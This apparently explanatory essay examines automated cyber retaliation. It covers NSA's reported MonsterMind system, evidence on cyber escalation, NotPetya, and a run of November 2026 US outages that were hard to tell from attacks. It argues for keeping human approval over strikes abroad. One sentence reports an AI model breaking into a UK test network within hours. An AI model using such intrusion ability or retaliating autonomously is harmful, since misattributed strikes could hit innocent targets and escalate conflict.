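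Very little of what was reported about MonsterMind has been independently confirmed. SecurityWeek attributed the news to a leaked document but did not quote one that describes the counterattack, and reported only that Wired had reviewed some of the leaked documents. In a companion article for Wired, Zetter (2014) called the details "scant" and wrote that the system "could be used" for retaliatory strikes. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described it as still "in the works". The US government has not publicly confirmed that the NSA finished or used MonsterMind. The agency was probably working on automatic detection and blocking, and may have been considering automatic counterattacks.

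American rules at the time would have made such a system hard to approve. A 2012 presidential directive, which Snowden also leaked, required the president's specific approval for cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences", except in emergencies. To strike back without human involvement, MonsterMind would have needed a standing approval or a way to predict that each strike would have only minor effects.

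Snowden's main objection was that attackers usually route their traffic through other people's computers. He told Bamford that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." The Moscow Times' *Snowden* (2014) reported that he feared a misfire could provoke a war with Russia, and that he called the programme the last straw before he leaked the documents.

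Better tracing would solve only part of this problem. Software could correctly identify the machine sending the malicious traffic and still hit an innocent hospital whose computer the attacker had hijacked. In Lin's terms, it would have identified the machine but not who was responsible.

Defenders of the programme can reply that its designers must have known that attackers use innocent people's machines. A speaker quoted in Zetter's article, *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, reposted by Infowarrior, makes this point but still considered counterattacks problematic. Designers could limit the software to very mild actions, such as slowing the traffic, but actions mild enough to be safe against a hospital would also do little to stop a foreign military.

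*Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?*, a post on the academic international relations blog Duck of Minerva, calls the system's automatic blocking "morally and legally unproblematic" but objects to automatic firing back. That is the right place to draw the line for escalation. Snowden raised a separate concern about blocking, arguing that the NSA would have to intercept all traffic entering the country to recognise the malicious part, which he considered an unconstitutional search.

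### How often cyber operations have led to escalation

Snowden's fear of war has little support in the history of cyber conflict so far. In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states, grouped into 45 disputes. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals were involved in any, and most incidents did little damage.

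*Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, extends an earlier count to 192 cyber operations between 2000 and 2014. Only 11 of these, about 6%, seem to have won a concession from the target. States that responded mostly did so at a similar or lower level. A later version of the dataset lists 429 incidents up to 2020, none of which started a war.

The datasets include only operations that someone discovered and made public. Snowden told Bamford, in a passage that Schneier quotes, about one that had stayed hidden. He said that NSA hackers trying to infiltrate a Syrian router broke it, cut off much of the country's internet, and could not repair the router remotely. The Syrians were too busy restoring the connection to look for the cause. The missing cases therefore probably include some dangerous mistakes, but a secret operation that led to war would be hard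 to keep out of the record.

Wargames also suggest that people are cautious about launching cyberattacks and about retaliating for them. Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the US Naval War College, examined six large wargames played there between 2011 and 2016. She reported in *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017) that in five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. They worried about provoking the other side, but they rarely responded with force when their own side suffered cyberattacks.

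In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Schneider then asked members of the American public about attacks on the United States that did comparable damage by different means. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, a distinction that official American policy does not make.

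*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports a larger wargame in which 580 players managed a nuclear crisis. Players who feared that their nuclear command systems could be hacked did not rush to strike first. But players who could hack the enemy's systems became more aggressive, and vulnerability encouraged some players to delegate launch decisions in advance or automate them. In this game, cyber conflict led to automation rather than the reverse, and that automation could make a later accident more likely.

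*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), by Erica and Shawn Lonergan, gives several reasons why cyberattacks tend not to escalate. A government that wants to retaliate with its own cyberattack needs access to a suitable target. Gaining that access can take months, and the government can lose it when the target installs a patch. Cyberattacks usually do limited, temporary damage. They are also often secret, so the victim can ignore one without looking weak in public.

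Cyber operations can help a government avoid violence. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike. The United States reportedly disabled Iranian military computers instead, and the crisis did not turn into a war.

### Whether the record applies to machines

People chose nearly all the targets in these datasets, usually after weeks or months of preparation, and decided whether to respond. If software chooses the targets and decides on the response, two of the Lonergans' reasons for restraint become weaker. A program with a standing order to strike back would respond to a secret intrusion that a minister could choose to ignore. Access may also become easier, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's test network in a median of 15.4 hours. The damage from each operation may stay limited, but an automated system could carry out many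 more of them.

Even a small risk of war per operation adds up when operations are frequent. If none of the 429 operations in the dataset started a war, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.7% per operation (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 ÷ 429). At the dataset's pace of about 20 operations a year, a risk that high would mean about one war every seven years. If an automated system struck back 1,000 times a year, the same risk would mean about seven wars a year. The real risk is surely far lower, but 429 operations are too few to show that it is low enough for automation on that scale.

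Self-spreading malware is the nearest thing to a test of whether automated cyber responses lead to escalation. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that wiped computers, through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting product. People launched it, but it then spread on its own to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. No war followed between Russia and the countries hit outside Ukraine, and Western governments responded with public accusations and sanctions, mostly in 2018. This is good evidence that even a very destructive automated operation need not cause a war.

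But people decided how to respond to NotPetya, and they did so slowly. If Denmark, Maersk's home country, had used software that traced the infection to its immediate source and fired back, it might have hit the Ukrainian company whose updates carried the malware. Investigators had time to learn that this company was itself a victim. NotPetya therefore supports both the claim that states tolerate cyber damage and Snowden's objection to automatic retaliation.

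### Seven outages in a week

In November 2026, a series of failures in the United States showed how hard it can be to tell an accident from an attack. The dates and causes below come mainly from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix |
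| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A fault in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An internal system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | NSA | Maintenance |

During the FAA failure, radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the government stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

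By 17 November, officials had ruled out a coordinated attack. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox Business he was "fairly confident", and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the events "completely unrelated". The next day, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries were not responsible. He had earlier suggested on television that AI might be to blame, according to *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026).

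Clayton attributed the NSA's outage to patching. In October, AI had helped to find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patches. *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) reports that the agency's statement mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts are compatible if staff installed the urgent patches during planned maintenance. An anonymous source confirmed Clayton's account in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), but the NSA has published no technical evidence.

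Clayton also blamed the rush to patch and upgrade systems for most of the other outages, but that claim is less well supported. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a detailed account only on 1 December. According to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had "forced through" the installation of a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line after a failed attempt on 21 October. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router. The two accounts differ slightly on where the fault lay, but both describe a botched upgrade and a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network, and neither mentions a security patch.

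Real attackers were also active that month. An intruder breached an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use for public data (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). Someone also appears to have broken into the FBI's national crime database on 19 November, two days after the NSA's network failed (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*). A rule that treated every failure in November as an accident would have misclassified both intrusions.

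### What an automated assessor would have needed

To judge on 17 November whether the country was under attack, software would first have needed to know how common accidental outages were. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a coordinated attack in any given week, and that such an attack would cause at least seven visible outages half the time. If accidents happen independently, the probability that the country is under attack then depends almost entirely on the usual number of accidental outages.

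| Accidental outages in an average week | Chance of seven or more by accident | Chance that a week with seven or more is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 86% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 1.5% |

If organisations were patching much faster in 2026 than before, accidental outages had probably become more common. Software that relied on the old outage rate could have rated an attack as almost certain when there was none. An official who had heard colleagues complain about the PHP patches would have known the old rate no longer applied.

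The assessor would also have needed records of recent changes to each network. The most useful fact about the FAA failure was that a technician had just installed a router, after a failed attempt three weeks earlier. The people in Arkansas who maintained the network knew this. A bank, several companies and a secret agency held the equivalent information about the other failures, and no single system is known to have had access to all of it.

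The router sent out thousands of connection attempts and flooded older parts of the network, much as an attacker overwhelms a system with traffic in a denial-of-service attack. A program that looked for suspicious traffic patterns, as MonsterMind would have done, might reasonably have mistaken this for an attack and raised an alarm. Better data from inside the network could have corrected the mistake, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that inadequate monitoring had contributed to the failure, according to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

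Software that could act only on the FAA's own network could have responded usefully even to a false alarm. Cutting off the source of the flood might have ended the failure sooner, whether that source was an attacker or a badly installed router. Engineers would first have had to make sure that the cut-off did not remove radar data that controllers needed. Software ordered to retaliate abroad would have had no correct target, because there was no attacker.

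Finally, the assessor would have needed to be able to answer "not yet known". Clayton qualified his conclusion with "based on what we know today" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). The public explanation for the FAA failure came 13 days later. Human assessors were also imperfect, and officials gave conflicting explanations at first. Their early mistakes did little harm because nobody launched an operation based on them.

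The official conclusion is probably right. Senator Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, also saw no indication of an attack, and the FAA's explanation is specific. But most of the evidence comes from organisations whose systems failed, and outsiders have not been able to check the logs.

### Containment at home and action abroad

Automated containment seems unlikely to cause escalation. It cuts off an intruder's access without damaging anything in the intruder's own country, and a government can hardly complain publicly that its spy has lost access. Companies already isolate machines and block traffic automatically, and there is no well-documented case of this provoking a foreign government. The main risk is disruption to the defender's own services.

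Very large-scale blocking might be an exception. If a government's software suddenly cut off all traffic from a rival during a crisis, the rival's analysts could mistake the automatic block for deliberate preparation for war. Requiring a person's approval for disconnections above a set size would reduce this risk with little downside.

Automated action abroad is largely untested. Governments have shown restraint in response to considerable cyber damage, including damage from programs that spread out of control, which gives some reason for optimism. But in those cases people nearly always had time to find out what had happened before they responded. A court-approved clean-up such as the Qakbot operation is only partly automated, because software acts on other people's machines after people have investigated and chosen them.

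Agencies could test the software's choice of targets without letting it attack anyone. For a year, it would record which foreign machine it would have struck and when, and investigators would later compare each choice with what they had learned about the attack. If the software repeatedly chose hijacked hospitals, or attributed the FAA's flood to a foreign attacker, the test would confirm Snowden's objection. A good result would show that the software could find the right target, but it wouldn't show how the target's government would react.

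Researchers could test that reaction by repeating Kreps and Schneider's survey, telling some respondents that a foreign leader had ordered a cyberattack and others that software had launched it automatically. Respondents might be more forgiving of an automated attack because nobody meant to attack them, or less forgiving because the software might strike again at any moment. Wargames with serving officials could make the same comparison over several rounds, with some teams approving each response and others setting rules for software in advance. If the automated teams fought no more often and no more violently than the others, researchers would have more reason to apply the historical record to automated operations.

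Historians could study the effect of speed by recording, where the evidence allows, how long the victim took to respond in each of the 429 incidents and whether a person chose every target. If the quickest responses led to further attacks more often than slow ones of similar severity, that would count against automating responses. Evidence on containment should be easier to collect, because agencies could publish how many machines and connections their software cut off each year and how often a foreign government protested or retaliated.
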